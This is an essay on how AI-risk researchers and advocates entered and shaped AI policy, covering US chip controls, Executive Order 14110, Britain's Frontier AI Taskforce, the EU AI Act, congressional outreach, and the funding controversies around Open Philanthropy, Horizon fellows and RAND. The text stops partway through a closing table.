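Britain changed direction faster than the United States. In March 2023 the government published a white paper that proposed no new AI law and left AI to existing regulators. In April it announced a £100 million taskforce to build Britain's own capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, and to encourage their safe use. By September the taskforce's main job was to test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and it had been renamed from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce.

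Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, was the main reason Ian Hogarth became chair of the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May and announced a summit on AI safety on 7 June. The government named Hogarth eleven days later. Hogarth had never worked in government, but he had invested in AI companies for years, had co-written a widely read annual survey of the field since 2018, and had published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". The essay came out when Sunak was looking for someone who knew the industry and took its risks seriously.

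In the taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth wrote that the department had employed only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he started. He recruited from universities and companies rather than the civil service. Yarin Gal of Oxford and David Krueger of Cambridge led the taskforce's early research, and Leung arrived from OpenAI that autumn. With so few researchers in the department, the adviser's ideal of an official who had quietly prepared there hardly applied.

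Civil-service experience was still necessary. Ilott had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID-19 strategy team. He knew how to hire quickly and get decisions from Downing Street, the general skill that 80,000 Hours expected government careers to teach. This knowledge was unrelated to AI, and there is no sign that he acquired it with AI in mind.

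The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognizing that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. By May 2024, according to Stanford HAI, Japan, France, Germany, Canada and several other governments had pledged to create institutes.

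Earlier work may have made Whitehall more receptive. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government said it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously, which was unusual for an official document at the time. But the strategy led to no institution, and nothing in the white paper of March 2023 suggests that one was coming. Without Sunak there would probably have been no summit. Under a chair with no interest in extreme risks, the £100 million would probably have gone to building and using models, as the April announcement described. Hogarth therefore seems to have changed what the taskforce did. He could do so because he could hire people trained at Oxford, Cambridge, DeepMind and OpenAI, some of whom had worked on AI risk for years.

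### The general-purpose rules in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated AI by its use, such as screening job applicants, and had no section on models that can be used for almost anything. The Council, which represents the member states, added provisions on general-purpose AI in the text it agreed on 6 December 2022, only six days after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have prompted them. The European Parliament added its own duties for foundation models in June 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules on these models with codes of conduct, but negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that kept the rules.

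The final law requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Stanford HAI records that the obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the Commission published a voluntary code on how to comply.

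Legislators and their staff did most of the drafting of the EU AI Act. They included Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament who had chaired its special committee on AI from 2020. Some early entrants to AI governance worked from outside. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, had lobbied since 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose systems. Its staff working on the Act included Risto Uuk, co-author of the 2019 paper on studying how policy gets made. Markus Anderljung, another author of *AI Policy Levers*, later served as a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the code of practice. Parliament would surely have responded to ChatGPT without them. They may have mattered more in 2021 and 2022, when fewer people were paying attention and it was unclear whether the Act would mention these models at all.

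### Early entrants and newcomers

Most of the early entrants did not work their way up as the career advice described. CSET opened in 2019, and two years later four people who had worked there were in the White House. They moved sideways into policy jobs when a new administration was hiring, so their appointments depended on the Democratic victory in 2020 as well as their expertise. Matheny had also gained his seniority elsewhere, by running a research agency for the intelligence services. McGuire fits the advice best. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he spent a decade as a State Department civil servant and returned to the department for the first months of Trump's second term.

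Most of the newcomers knew AI but were new to government. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. On 25 July the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and two professors, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Russell had written a book on the dangers of AI in 2019. Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had begun to speak publicly about extreme risks only that spring. By September he was on the UK taskforce's advisory board, and after Bletchley the British government asked him to chair an international scientific report on AI safety. He later chaired a group drafting the EU's code. His rise is consistent with what the Australian interviews found about how politicians find experts.

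Bengio's reputation had taken three decades to build and Hogarth's contacts about ten years, so neither case supports the claim that a determined beginner can become influential within 12 months. Both cases do show that people with standing in a technical field or an industry can gain political influence within weeks, even if they have not positioned themselves in government.

Companies gained the most places at hearings. Stanford HAI counted five AI-related witnesses in Congress in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share rose from 13% to 37%, and academia's fell to 15%. The 13% must come from another year or from several years combined, since one witness out of five would already be 20%. In 2025, about 38 witnesses came from industry and about 15 from universities.

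Newcomers generally held the public roles, such as chair or witness, while early entrants more often helped write the text. This may partly reflect who gets noticed, since reporters attend hearings but a drafter becomes known only if a former colleague gives an interview. Other early entrants may have spent 2023 in departments that had no part in these decisions.

It is also hard to say who was following the advice. No public source states that Matheny, Chhabra, Khan, McGuire or Buchanan took a job because of the argument for positioning. Buchanan has said that he was working on cyber operations and found AI intriguing. China Tech Threat's *Summarizing CSET on Security Without Collateral Damage* describes Khan's background in physics and intellectual-property law, which would suit someone studying chips regardless of his views on extinction. Flynn and Toner did belong to the circle that made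 the argument. Open Philanthropy funded much of this expertise, but its grants are evidence of its own hopes and don't establish why each employee took the job. Estevez and Borman, the people at BIS who could turn a White House decision into an enforceable rule, had both been in government long before anyone gave this advice.

### How strong the evidence of influence is

The case for counterfactual influence, meaning the difference a person made compared with whoever would otherwise have held the role, is strongest for the chip controls. CSET published its briefs up to three years before the decision, so nobody can have invented the connection afterwards. Buchanan and Sullivan both describe staff who kept the issue alive, and according to Carnegie's account, which draws on a senior Treasury official as well as NSC staff, the NSC pushed for the controls despite the Treasury's objections. But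 the witnesses who praise the controls may be partial, since they helped create them, and Chhabra, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, now runs national security policy at Anthropic, which favours restricting chip sales to China. Biden and Sullivan also wanted to be tough on China, and might have hired other people who proposed something similar. Buchanan adds that the policy did not depend on any belief about artificial general intelligence, since the same chips are useful for modelling nuclear weapons and breaking codes.

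There is reasonable evidence that early entrants influenced the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110, but almost none that they were needed for the rest of the order. Politico's report relies on a recording of RAND staff describing their own work to colleagues, a friendly audience. The White House has not published the order's successive drafts, which would show who proposed the reporting threshold and what it replaced.

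In Britain, the taskforce's change of purpose between April and September 2023 is documented, as is the number of researchers it started with, but it is much harder to divide the credit for the change. Sunak's meeting with the company heads, the open letters that scientists signed that spring, Hogarth's appointment and the plan for a summit all came within about three months, and any of them could have moved the taskforce towards safety. Leung and the other researchers clearly made the institute more capable, but they joined after the government had chosen its direction, so they influenced how well it carried out the decision.

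The evidence is weakest in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute asked for rules on general-purpose models and the EU adopted some, but many other organizations also lobbied on the Act, and the Council and Parliament had their own reasons for adopting such rules. Comparing the institute's submissions clause by clause with the Council's drafts from 2021 and 2022 would be a fairer test of its influence than comparing them with the final law, because by late 2023 almost everyone in the negotiations had views on ChatGPT.

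## Whether people in position had proposals and pressed them

The officials who won the argument over chip controls could draw on research that CSET had been publishing since 2019. Most of the field had nothing so specific to offer when politicians started asking about AI in early 2023. Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the field's work, had long been wary of backing particular policies. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) explains why. Open Philanthropy's staff doubted whether many possible goals could be achieved. They were also unsure whether achieving them would be good or bad for society in the long run, which they called "sign uncertainty".

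Suppose a licensing law has a 55% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 10 units, a tenth of the value of a law certain to do 100 units of good. A funder who sees most proposals this way will reasonably spend more on finding out which ones help than on getting any of them adopted.

### What the field could propose by May 2023

To reduce the uncertainty, the research organization Rethink Priorities surveyed people it believed were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance. Open Philanthropy commissioned the work. In October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, Rethink Priorities sent the survey to 229 people, and 107 replied. It asked them how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, what overall plan they thought could get humanity through the development of advanced AI, how likely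 they thought a catastrophe was, and when they expected the technology to arrive.

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* appeared in March 2023, when interest in AI was rising fast. The public post described the project but not its results. Readers had to request a summary, and Rethink Priorities expected them to follow its rules on sharing it. It said it would probably approve every request, but a congressional aide searching for ideas that spring could not have looked up which of the 53 goals the field favoured.

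A public list came a month later. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, recalled his own statement of two years earlier that it was hard to know which goals would help, and wrote that much had changed. Six of his ideas concerned control over the most capable models and the chips used to train them:

- export controls on the models themselves
- security features built into advanced chips
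- a register of those chips, with licences for large clusters
- licences to develop frontier models
- strict information security
- safety testing, partly by independent auditors

The other proposals were government funding for AI safety research and defensive security, an antitrust exemption to let companies cooperate on safety, incident reporting, clearer liability for harm, and a way to cut power to large computing clusters in an emergency.

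Several of the twelve ideas depend on one another. If the government licenses frontier models but doesn't track chips, a developer can train a model on hardware the government doesn't know about. If it doesn't know who is developing such models, it can't easily make the developers follow security rules. An official who adopted only one or two ideas might therefore get much less than a sixth of the benefit of adopting all twelve.

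Muehlhauser thought any of the ideas on his list might do more harm than good, claimed none of them as his own, and knew of none that anyone had worked out in enough detail to implement immediately. He published the list because many people had been asking him for policy ideas after the recent advances in AI. Flynn had expected research to produce recommendations, which would then bring people into action. In 2023 the demand came first, and the field responded with a list of ideas in outline.

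The Centre for the Governance of AI, the successor to Dafoe's group at Oxford, asked a narrower question and got much more agreement. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil-society groups. The 51 who replied rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do and, on average, agreed with every one. About 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit it, restrict how customers use it, and hire people to attack it in search of flaws.

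This was a useful list, but people easily agree on statements that general. The statements about audits did not settle who would do them, what a model would have to pass or who could stop a release if it failed. Schuett and colleagues also chose whom to invite, and 41 of the 92 people invited did not answer. Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist who had covered policymaking in Washington for many years, told 80,000 Hours in July 2023 that he had talked to some of the auditors and was far from convinced that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them. He feared that companies would use a passed audit as proof of safety when it proved little.

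Some of Muehlhauser's ideas did reach governments:

| Idea in April 2023 | Closest later measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on frontier models | BIS rule of January 2025 covering the most advanced closed models | BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
| Licences for frontier models | Reports under Executive Order 14110; licensing plans from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) and from Senator Romney's group (2024) | Trump revoked the order; Congress passed neither plan |
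| Tracking chips and licensing clusters | Reports on large clusters under the same order | Trump revoked the order |
| Security and testing requirements | EU AI Act, for models that pose systemic risk | In force since August 2025 |
| Incident reporting | EU AI Act; California's SB 53 (2025) | In force |
| Liability and emergency shutdown | California's SB 1047 (2024) | The legislature passed it; the governor vetoed it |

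The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy*, which records the Romney group's April 2024 framework, also counts nine "AI Insight Forums" that four senators held in late 2023, so Congress had plenty of discussion. But the only measures in the table still in force are European or Californian, while Muehlhauser was writing about US policy and most of the career advice was about federal jobs. The table can't show that his list caused any of these measures, because the ideas were already circulating when he collected them.

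### What congressional staff asked for

The best account of how such ideas were received in Congress comes from Akash Wasil, who went to Washington on his own initiative in May and June 2023. He was working on governance at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, and had almost no policy experience. He emailed the staff who handled technology policy and met 50 to 70 of them. He described the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (2023), a dialogue published under the forum names Orpheus and hath.

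Most of the staffers Wasil met had no firm views on extinction from AI, wanted somebody to explain what a large language model was, and found it plausible that AI could threaten global security. He had expected them to treat talk of extinction as science fiction. Few planned to do anything about the threat, because they had perhaps a hundred other priorities. About a tenth of the offices were thinking of writing AI legislation or joining somebody else's effort, and Wasil counted roughly four staffers who both cared a lot about extinction and could help move a bill. He thought finding those four was most of the value of the trip.

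Many staffers asked whether he had draft legislation. He had a paper of more than 20 pages describing a licensing system, written for a Commerce Department agency. He later wished he had brought a short bill and a one-page summary. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group founded that year, published a full model bill in April 2024, almost a year after those meetings. Kingdon describes policy entrepreneurs as waiting with their solutions ready, but here the advocates had to write theirs after officials asked for it.

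These are one person's impressions, and Wasil warned that staff are paid to be polite and would never have told him he had wasted their time. The better evidence is that a minority of them helped him afterwards. Some sent him drafts their offices were working on, some introduced him to colleagues, and he met two members of Congress this way. He spoke mostly to legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below the chief of staff and the legislative director, so their openness may be weak evidence of how their bosses would have voted.

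Klein made a related complaint when he told 80,000 Hours that friends who thought AI might kill everyone couldn't tell him what they thought of the work of Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They asked who Representative Ted Lieu was, and they hadn't read the speech in which Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, set out his approach to AI. Meanwhile, politicians were learning about AI from the heads of the companies building it. In Klein's experience, about seven people decide any given issue in Congress, and the first job is to find out who they are and whom they listen to.

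His advice was close to what the career advisers had been saying since 2017. A crisis would probably come, and officials would then use whatever proposals were available from people they knew and trusted. He wanted "ideas on the shelf, not in your drawer", because a staffer can't use a document she has never seen. The Rethink Priorities survey results did not meet that standard.

Klein was generalizing from his friends, and the chip controls show he was wrong about part of the government. Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan had excellent access in the White House. But Wasil consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance before his trip and found that the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer. So both criticisms fit Congress much better than the executive branch. The early entrants had gone where a small group could persuade a president, which is quicker than assembling majorities in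 two chambers, but the next president can undo the result alone.

### The case for restraint

People who preferred to work quietly often had practical reasons. An official who publicly campaigns against her own administration's policy can't expect to see the next draft. US tax law prevents charities from making lobbying a substantial part of their work, which pushes donors and staff towards research and education. Some organizations avoid presenting themselves as AI safety groups because they want to reach people who distrust the label, or because they don't want senators to attack them.

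Advocates of restraint also think a bad first impression is damaging. If a 24-year-old tells a committee aide that the world will end in 2027, the aide may put the next three visitors in the same category. Radical demands can make moderate ones look unreasonable by association, while a small success can make the next step seem normal. One fairly prominent person in AI governance told Wasil not to go to Washington, and several others were unsure. Wasil himself accepted that some people there would lose influence if they said everything they believed.

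Klein's experience supports part of this argument too. He told 80,000 Hours that he had covered many issues that got attention for years without any result, and that a contested subject in the headlines is often harder to legislate on than one a special committee is handling quietly. He also thought licensing would struggle in Congress because it would look like a government-protected monopoly for the few companies able to afford the lawyers. Neither Senate licensing plan passed.

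If an official persuades her director to drop a harmful clause before a rule is published, nobody outside the office knows the clause existed. 80,000 Hours' interviewees described this kind of success most often. Public records therefore can't distinguish an official who blocked several bad ideas from one who attended meetings and agreed with everybody.

All of this is a good argument for individuals to be discreet, but a weaker one for a whole field, because somebody has to make the public case that a sympathetic official can point to. Wasil noticed this in his own meetings. On 30 May 2023, CAIS published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading scientists and the heads of the main AI companies signed it. Wasil had helped draft it with low expectations, and he started citing it to staff as soon as it came out. He later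 guessed that his contribution to it had more than a hundred times the impact of many other things he did.

### The case that the inside strategy held people back

After his trip, Wasil thought many people overestimated how much was going on behind the scenes in Washington, especially in Congress. He knew of a few semi-secret efforts, but for the most part, he wrote, "I don't think anyone has the ball." He found the local culture so protective of existing relationships that it discouraged newcomers from trying anything and made it hard for him to speak directly. In his meetings, he listed the danger of losing control of AI among several others and rarely made it his main point, although it was one of his main concerns. He said he would emphasize it more if he did the trip again.

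He worried more about incentives. Claims to have good relationships with important people are hard to check, and the relationships may matter only if one of those people becomes central to AI policy, which he thought had perhaps a 1% to 10% chance of happening. A funder who rewards such claims may therefore give money and authority to people who accumulate influence and never use it. The career advice was vulnerable to the same problem, because it told people to build up standing for years without specifying when to use it.

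Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, made this case at greatest length in a series of forum posts that began in May 2025. In the first post, he also asked for money. Traditional donors had turned down CAIP, which existed to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws, and it would have to close within 30 days unless others funded it. It closed later that year.

In the third post, he used organizations' websites and LinkedIn pages to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He argued that the ratio should be reversed, because research helps only by making advocates more effective, and so does little good when there are few of them.

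The count depends more on definitions than it appears to. He left out CAIP's ten staff, who would lower the ratio to about 3.1 if all of them counted as advocates. He also tried including researchers' own meetings with officials, assuming that researchers spent 10% of their time on these and were half as effective as professionals, and the ratio was still almost three to one. If they spent a quarter of their time on meetings and were just as effective, it would be about 1.4. Nobody has measured how much time researchers spend on these meetings or how effective they are. He excluded government employees because they aren't supposed to lobby, so the figures don't cover the insiders whom the career advice was meant to produce.

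The surveyor comparison also fails for the chip controls, because researchers took jobs in the White House and argued for the controls themselves. It works better for legislation, where someone has to visit hundreds of offices repeatedly.

Green-Lowe's *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), the fourth post, answers the reasons people give for waiting. Some worried that nobody knows which policies are good. He replied that making a developer consult an insurer, auditor or regulator before releasing a billion-dollar model is better than leaving the decision to a chief executive under pressure to ship. He thought Muehlhauser's "tentative" support was out of date by 2025. Others worried that the field lacked skilled advocates, and he replied that people learn advocacy only by doing it. He also thought delay would not help, because a bill that imposes duties on large companies will meet opposition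 whenever it is introduced. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024.

He also estimated that a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support might produce working regulations by about October 2027, after Congress had passed it and an agency had hired staff and written the rules. Since no such support existed, and building it might take three years, he thought 2030 was more realistic. That timeline is a serious problem for anyone planning to wait for a crisis before starting work.

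His case is weakest on the point the funder doubted most. It is easy to believe that some regulation would be better than none, but much harder to show that a particular bill would be, after companies' lawyers and 535 legislators had changed it. He was also seeking money for the kind of work he said was most valuable, which doesn't make him wrong but is a reason to check his figures.

Commenters on the fourth post disagreed about whether quiet work had already backfired. One thought that people concerned about AI safety had taken technical proposals to the Biden administration, got some of them into Executive Order 14110, and so created lasting Republican opposition to something that had been fairly neutral. Another thought the opposition was real but weak. Green-Lowe agreed, saying that Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear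 the new administration's position. But he called it careless to push for an order that only one party supported, especially one that would have let a company report a dangerous model and then release it anyway. The first commenter replied that having to report bad test results gives a company a strong reason to improve them.

Open Philanthropy has published less about its side of the funding dispute. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (November 2024), Muehlhauser tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about its grants. He wrote that it has limited money, staff and knowledge, declines the vast majority of opportunities it sees, and can't do many important things or isn't the right organization to do them. Green-Lowe's series came six months later, so this wasn't a reply to it. The post is a fair warning against treating a refusal as a judgment of the work, but it doesn't explain why advocacy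 in Congress received so much less money than research.

### Telling quiet influence from silence

The public record contains two reasonably well-documented episodes in which early entrants shaped US policy: the chip controls and the reporting rules in the executive order. We could see this record if there were only two episodes of real influence and both became public, or if there were 20 and each had a 10% chance of becoming public, in which case we would expect to see about two. Distinguishing these possibilities requires estimating how often quiet influence becomes public, and collecting more success stories won't help with that.

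A better test would choose a set of decisions before looking at who was involved, then examine the drafts of each. For example, a researcher could take 30 federal decisions on AI from 2021 to 2024 and compare the offices where early entrants worked with similar offices where they didn't. She could track which clauses were added or removed between drafts and interview the people who lost each argument as well as those who won. The Carnegie Endowment came closest with the chip controls, by interviewing a Treasury official alongside the NSC staff. But one case chosen because it succeeded can't show how often such efforts succeed.

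People could also create the evidence. An official could leave a dated note of what she hoped to change with someone who would open it in five years. Wasil wanted people in Washington to state their beliefs, their policy goals, and their wins and losses. Green-Lowe proposed counting the edits a group got into bills and the endorsements that congressional offices quoted in press releases. Such counts would give more credit for public activity than for quietly blocking bad ideas, but they would at least show when a group that had claimed great influence for years couldn't name a sentence it had changed.

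The evidence for open advocacy isn't much better. *Talking to Congress*, which examines whether constituents' letters and calls influence policy, draws on ten discussions with current and former staff and about 50 hours of research. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is by a participant in a conference of PauseAI, a protest group that wants a treaty between the United States and China to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The participant found meetings with congressional staff encouraging but hard to evaluate, as Wasil had found his own meetings three years earlier.

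In a later review of his dialogue, Wasil wrote that there was little point any more in telling officials that AI mattered for national security, because they already believed it. He recommended instead bringing them explanations of specific dangers, especially systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, along with draft legislation and memos with a specific request for a named agency. Once the agency's files are open, anyone can check whether such a memo led to anything. The public can begin requesting papers from Biden's White House in January 2030, although he may keep confidential advice from his aides closed until 2037.

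## Suspicion, reversal and the new attention of 2026

Reporters uncovered some of this quiet influence years before archival records could have revealed it. On 13 October 2023, Politico described a network of AI advisers funded by Open Philanthropy, and on 15 December it described RAND's part in Executive Order 14110. Both articles cast suspicion on roughly what the career advisers had recommended. People worried about advanced AI had taken posts close to decisions, with help from a donor who shared their worry.

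### Fellows on a donor's payroll

The October article was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and places them in government offices and think tanks for a year or two. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Politico found Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. The three senators helping Schumer lead the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, co-author of one of the licensing plans, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for congressional committees.

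This was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government. Politico's sources objected to the donor, Open Philanthropy, which had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that its network would steer Congress towards the long-term risks of AI and away from rules that would restrict those companies sooner.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, had helped start CSET, where he met many technical experts who couldn't get a first job in policy. He answered the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class of fellows, but Zwetsloot said it had been "really hands-off". Fellows and their hosts decided what to work on, and Horizon refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He added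 that people who had worked at AI companies were sometimes quite critical of them.

That answers the charge that a donor was instructing fellows. It is a weaker answer to concerns about selection, since a programme whose applicants mostly agree with each other can shift opinion in Congress without instructing anybody. Horizon says it does not screen for ideology. Two years later the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows' views varied widely and that some were sceptical of effective altruism.

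The Examiner also tried to connect fellows to particular policies. One supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched them at BIS. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. So the public knows where the fellows worked and on what subjects, but not which clauses, if any, they wrote.

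### RAND and the Senate inquiry

Politico reported in December that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. The funders' own entries total $16 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists $10.5 million, awarded in the month Biden signed the order, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists another $5.5 million. Good Ventures is the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Matheny could spend both gifts at his discretion.

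Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy helped fund, told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that the article had a "conspiratorial tone" and that RAND had advised policymakers for decades. He said neither he nor his centre had been involved in the order or known about it, and that the order's rules on protecting models from theft repeated promises companies had made to the White House months earlier. He also found the connections unsurprising, since effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety.

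RAND's spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order, though RAND's researchers had given technical advice at officials' request. The Examiner quotes Matheny telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" the coming order. Both statements can be true, because his staff's work could have informed the order without Matheny drafting any of it.

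The articles became material for a Senate inquiry. In mid-2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four agencies asking who was paying their temporary AI staff (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*). In September he demanded that RAND explain its role in the order and name everyone who had worked on it. He pointed out in his letter that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott of RAND had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed it (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The overlap suggests that RAND influenced the order, but Alstott may have been recommending things he already knew the White House was considering.

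Later that year Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as foreign agents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) cites the British centre for co-hosting a conference in San Francisco, lobbying federal officials and submitting comments. Much of this is ordinary think-tank work. Cruz is a hostile source, and his letters wrongly call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies. But he became the committee's chairman in January 2025, so his suspicions then came with real power over AI legislation.

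### Ngo's explanation and the answers to it

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, offered a general explanation in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence inside governments and companies, prefers to hire and fund people who share its concerns, and recruits students. Ngo accepted that nobody achieves anything without some of this, but he thought the community did it more than most advocacy groups because its members care about effectiveness, feel that time is short, and concentrate on elites with similar motives.

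People outside the community cannot check its motives, and selfish and unselfish people seeking power often behave alike. Ngo therefore thought it sensible for outsiders to ignore stated reasons and judge an action by who gains power from it. He expected outsiders' resistance to grow because more people would see control of AI as worth fighting for, including people very good at winning such fights.

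One of his remedies was to pursue legitimacy, for example by informing the public or designing checks on concentrated power. Another was to care less about whether decision-makers currently worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, since competent people would start to worry on their own as the systems improved. The second remedy conflicts with the case for positioning people who already worry about AI. He later added a warning against seeing it as one's job to "ensure" a good outcome, because people who think this way will try to control everyone who might spoil the plan.

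A reviewer who returned to the post later thought its facts were right but its advice almost irrelevant. In the reviewer's view, American politics now sorts people into parties so thoroughly that any prominent issue becomes partisan, and only changes to the electoral system would prevent that. The reviewer concluded that even if AI safety advocates behave politely, they have to accept some polarization to get enough attention to pass laws.

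The timing of Trump's opposition to the order supports the reviewer. At a rally in Iowa on 2 December 2023, 13 days before Politico's article about RAND, he promised to cancel it. He cited censorship, which is also the main theme of Cruz's letter. A public campaign met fierce resistance too. OpenAI, Meta, Google and many investors fought California's SB 1047, even though it had named sponsors and open hearings.

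Ngo's theory better explains who attracts suspicion. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973 with little controversy, and many scientific societies share the cost. Horizon began with one dominant donor whose views were well known.

### Whether disclosure would have helped

Much of the information about Open Philanthropy's influence was public, although Lazzaro described the organization as exerting it "covertly". Horizon listed its fellows on its website. Both RAND grants were online by June 2024, when Cruz's staff consulted them. The VentureBeat reporter had interviewed Nevo for an article on protecting AI models without noticing his connections, then found them with a few searches after reading Politico. But a senator's constituent or a reporter on deadline wouldn't have known what to look for.

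Agencies do not have to report assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to the government's central personnel office, so the public could not look up how many outside groups were paying officials' salaries.

Fuller disclosure would have weakened the charge of secrecy, but it wouldn't have satisfied Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who told the Examiner that it was improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. It also wouldn't have won over people who thought extinction was a distraction. Ian Hogarth's views were public before he took over the British taskforce, and Politico still ran a critical article on the influence of AI "doomers" on Sunak. Open records can also provide evidence for new accusations, since the Examiner took its evidence on export controls from profiles of fellows that Horizon had published.

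The suspicion also continued after the reforms. Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, and Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November. Five months later, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny had hired Ben Buchanan into the White House from CSET, which had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it monthly. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

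Disclosure probably matters most to the people an official works with. A director whose adviser tells her in the first week that a donor pays his salary can decide how much weight to give his advice, and she won't feel deceived when a newspaper reports it. No study compares offices that knew with offices that didn't. The placements continued after the articles, with Republican offices still taking fellows and many fellows getting permanent jobs.

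### What survived 2024 and 2025

SB 1047 was the first of the large reversals. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. They could also have been sued if the model caused a catastrophe they had failed to take reasonable care to prevent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a rule based on size would miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security.

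Newsom then asked a group of academics to recommend something better. Wiener turned their report into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires reports on safety incidents and published plans for managing catastrophic risks. It dropped the vetoed bill's liability and shutdown rules. As with the wiretap powers in the PATRIOT Act, proposals that had failed once were ready when lawmakers tried again, though here they came back weaker.

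President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. By the end of that week, Frazier, Gavoor and Patja (2025), in *Aram Gavoor on the Trump Administration's AI Pivot*, had discussed the revocation as part of a turn towards "relentless innovation". A RAND paper had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and had recommended that Congress consider something more permanent. In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reporting rules routine, but never finished it. A finished rule would have been harder to remove, though BIS could still have declined to enforce it.

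The fate of the other measures depended less neatly on their legal form:

| Measure | What it rested on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules in Executive Order 14110 | A president's order | Revoked, January 2025 |
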